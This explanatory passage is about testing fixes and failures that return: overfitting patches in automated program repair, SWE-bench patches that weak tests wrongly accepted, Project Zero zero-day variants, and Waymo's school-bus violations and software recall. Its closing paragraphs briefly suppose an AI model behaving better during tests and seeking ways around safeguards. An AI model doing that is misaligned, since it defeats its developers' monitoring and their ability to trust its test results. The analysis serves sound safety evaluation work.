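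Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed each of GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again. It produced no patches. They suggest that GenProg's limited set of possible edits may have contained no correct patch, or that its search was too inefficient to find one. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 faults from *Defects4J*, a collection of faults in Java programs. Automatically generated tests changed which patches a repair tool produced, but did little to turn wrong patches into right ones.

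Some repair tools derive a patch by analysing what the code means, rather than searching by trial and error. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found that these tools also overfit. Human programmers did much better than GenProg on the same defects. Their patches were usually correct, even though the existing tests would have accepted worse ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that a repairer needs information beyond whether the tests pass.

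### Patches written by language models

Language models have some of that information, because they can read the problem report and have learned from a lot of other code. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and checks its patch with tests the model hasn't seen.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three such systems in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The benchmark had accepted 7.8% of the patches even though they failed the project's own full set of tests. The researchers also generated new tests to compare each accepted patch with the developers' own patch, and found differences in 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference is not always an error, since a problem can have several good solutions, but on inspection they judged 28.6% of the differing patches certainly wrong. Altogether,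 the weak tests had raised the systems' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

This is a far better record than GenProg's, whose accepted patches were correct for only two of 18 defects. The errors also have a different cause. The models had not tuned their patches to the benchmark's tests, which were therefore held out, but the tests covered too little of what the patches should do.

When the fault is a security flaw, the obvious way to test a fix is to replay the original attack. ClearView, an older repair tool that does not use a language model, monitors a program in normal use and learns rules that always hold for its data. When an attack breaks a rule, ClearView patches the program to enforce it. Qi and colleagues judged that it successfully patched nine of ten flaws, but confirmed only that at least four patches were correct. A patch can stop an attack and still leave the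 program doing the wrong thing, so testers also need to test ordinary use.

### Security flaws that came back

Attackers give security patches a severe held-out test, because they can study what a patch changed and look for another way to reach the same flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown security flaws, tracks *zero-days*, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Maddie Stone of Project Zero reported that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of already patched flaws. She judged that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. In 2020, the team linked six of 24 zero-days to flaws that were already public.

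Stone described two ways for a flaw to come back. In some cases, the first patch blocked the known attack but left the underlying fault in place, so attackers found another route to it. The patched software would have passed a replay of the known attack. In other cases, the first patch worked, but a later change to the software undid it. Replaying the old attack after each update would have caught that.

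These figures don't show how often patches fail. The count starts with successful attacks that somebody noticed and works back to earlier patches, so it leaves out every patch that attackers tried and failed to get round. The share of variants could even rise while patches improved, if entirely new flaws became harder to find.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

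Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road. The older features had not caused this problem before the release.

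Waymo traced the first known case to September 22. In October, its engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a fix. NHTSA opened an investigation that month after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo approved the fix on October 30 and installed it in every affected car between November 5 and 17, "following successful validation". The filing does not describe the validation, which may have included replays, new scenarios or both.

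The fix addressed a cause of the failures rather than only one street or one type of bus. The updated software no longer prioritised clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus with flashing lights. The same release also improved the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses in other ways.

The violations continued. Austin ISD (2025), the school district of Austin, Texas, sent Waymo a letter on November 20 listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five had happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in writing that updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars without the update, since the installation took until November 17. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered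 its existing fix sufficient and would not suspend service, but in early December it announced a voluntary recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles.

The district also offered Waymo a place to test. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a session in a district car park in early December with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it was working with the district to collect data on light patterns and conditions. If Waymo used that data to adjust its software, the session supplied development cases and could not also serve as a held-out test.

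A session like this can't reveal much about a rare failure in any case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car used to pass one bus in every 1,000 it met and a fix cut this to one in 2,000. In a test with 200 encounters, the old software would have an 82% chance of making no errors and the new software a 90% chance.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. The four new violations came over nine weeks that included school holidays, a slower rate than the 1.5 a week the district had recorded up to November 20. The fix probably helped, although the numbers are small enough that the drop could be due to chance. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If the first occurred in May, before the August release, that release can't explain every case.

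### A recurrence with a different cause

One of the January violations shows how hard it is to decide whether an old failure has returned. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, described the violation in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person Waymo employs to advise its cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

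Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but by its account the car moved off for some reason other than its software wrongly calculating that it was blocking the bus. The violation would have happened even if the fix for that fault had worked perfectly. A replay of the car's software alone, without a person answering its queries, would have missed the violation.

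Whether this counts as the same failure depends on how the testers define the bucket. If the bucket contains every case where a car must wait for a school bus, it includes the January violation, and the fix addressed only part of the bucket. This definition comes from traffic law and is the one that matters for the children's safety. A narrower definition, limited to cases where the software classifies the car as blocking the bus, excludes the January violation but is the right one for checking whether this particular fix worked.

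On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

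Most incidents can come after a fix even when the fix greatly reduces their rate, if the period after it is much longer than the period before. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo completed the fix, and the query came almost a year later. If the cars met the same number of school buses each month, about 86% of the incidents since mid-September would have come after the fix if it had no effect, and about 55% if it cut the monthly rate by 80%. Measuring how much the fix achieved would require the number of school-bus encounters and violations in each period.

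The same missing figure affects comparisons with human drivers. About 98% of the drivers whom Austin cites for passing a school bus don't receive a second citation, according to FOX 7 Austin, whereas Waymo's cars were cited repeatedly. But Waymo says its cars safely encounter school buses thousands of times each week. One person encounters far fewer, so a fleet running the same software would probably have repeat violations even if it were much more careful than the average driver.

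### Fixing each case or the shared cause

NVIDIA researchers Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that developers should expect trouble if they mainly repair failures as they appear. They call this the *reactive flywheel*, in which developers log each error, patch the model and release it again. They prefer a *proactive flywheel*, in which developers map each error to the task conditions behind it, such as stopping for public service vehicles in traffic, and then improve the model across the whole of each condition. The map of conditions, which they derive from written requirements, closely resembles Hollander's coverage map.

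The paper's opening example is weaker than its argument. The paper contrasts a 2023 crash, in which a car on a driver-assistance system hit a parked fire truck, with a 2025 incident involving a parked school bus, and infers that the maker patched the first problem but not the shared cause. Its evidence for the patch is that nobody reported more fire-truck crashes. But the articles it cites concern two different Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and in the 2025 incident the car knocked down child-sized dummies, not people.

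The mathematical argument rests on the *coupon collector's problem*. Someone who collects picture cards from cereal boxes gets new ones quickly at first, but spends most of the time waiting for the last few. Chang and colleagues imagine *M* scenarios in which a model fails, each equally likely to come up in a given round. If it comes up and still needs fixing, the developers succeed with probability *p*<sub>R</sub>. When *s* scenarios remain, the chance of fixing one in the next round is *p*<sub>R</sub>*s*/*M*, so the expected wait is *M*/(*p*<sub>R</sub>*s*) rounds. Adding up these waits gives the expected time to fix everything:

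(*M*/*p*<sub>R</sub>)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*).

Now suppose that the scenarios fall into *K* equal groups, each with a shared cause. The developers try to fix a whole group whenever one of its members comes up, and succeed with probability *p*<sub>P</sub>. The expected time becomes

(*K*/*p*<sub>P</sub>)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*).

If there are 1,000 scenarios and each attempted fix has a 50% chance of working, fixing them one at a time takes about 15,000 rounds. The first 500 take about 1,400 rounds and the last 500 take about 13,600. If the scenarios form 50 groups of 20, and a group fix works only 25% of the time, the developers finish in about 900 rounds and attempt about 200 repairs instead of 2,000. In this example, fixing by group would still be faster even if each attempt had only a 1.6% chance of working.

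The model assumes that a group fix either works in all 20 scenarios or fails, and that the developers know which. It therefore doesn't address how to tell whether a fix works, which is the most important question when testing one. If the developers replayed only the scenario they had seen, they could strike all 20 off the list with 19 still broken.

The formulas also treat each failure as having a single cause, but cars have passed school buses for at least two apparent reasons. The formulas treat all scenarios as equally common, whereas in real use some failures happen far more often than others. A reactive team therefore fixes the common ones early. Its overall failure rate could fall quickly even if it never sees the rarest failures, which is less reassuring when those are the dangerous ones.

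Chang and colleagues accept that urgent failures need quick, reactive patches, and that patching may be enough if the possible errors are few, if they share no useful causes, or if group fixes are vastly harder to achieve. Their formulas assume that a fixed scenario stays fixed, but retraining can bring old failures back, as they note elsewhere in the paper. The formulas therefore omit a main benefit of keeping old cases, which is catching failures that return. Some of Project Zero's variants were old failures that had returned. Waymo's cars started driving off too early after an update to a different part of the software. Rerunning a large enough set of old school-bus encounters on that update might have exposed the fault before it reached the road.

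Keeping old failures on file also lets developers retry a failed fix sooner. In the model, developers whose patch fails can't try again until the same scenario comes up again by chance. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, the backlog of failures seen but not fixed reaches about 250. A team that keeps its incidents on file can rerun them at any time and work through that backlog, but it still has to wait for failures that nobody has seen.

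### How far the comparison with language models goes

Smith and colleagues could isolate overfitting because they scored the same patch on both sets of tests and changed nothing else. But their programs were only about 20 lines long, and a repair tool that rearranges existing code can't draw on the reasons a fix is right. Anthropic's experiments with advice conversations suggest that a language model trained on good reasons can apply them in unfamiliar situations. The size of the generalisation gap in program repair is therefore a poor guide to its size in a retrained model.

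Waymo's record is closer to real use, but investigators can't use it to isolate a cause in the same way. The later violations could have come from a fix that was too narrow, a second fault, an error by a remote assistant, or more driving near schools. Investigators can still read the code and the car's logs, and Waymo could name the release that introduced the fault. Retraining a language model changes a huge number of internal values at once, so its developers usually can't tell which change repaired a failure or caused a new one, and they depend more heavily on tests.

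Driverless cars are also easier to test than AI models in one respect, because a car has no reason to behave better during a test. Software attackers adapt to fixes, so in this respect the security record is a better guide to a model that looks for ways around a safeguard.

Outsiders know about the violations in Austin largely because the school district had cameras on its buses and sent the recordings to the police. In its December recall filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, when the district had already documented at least 19 violations. The district's count didn't depend on Waymo. When an AI developer restores a model to internal use, as OpenAI did, it usually has only its own monitors to detect whether the failure has returned.
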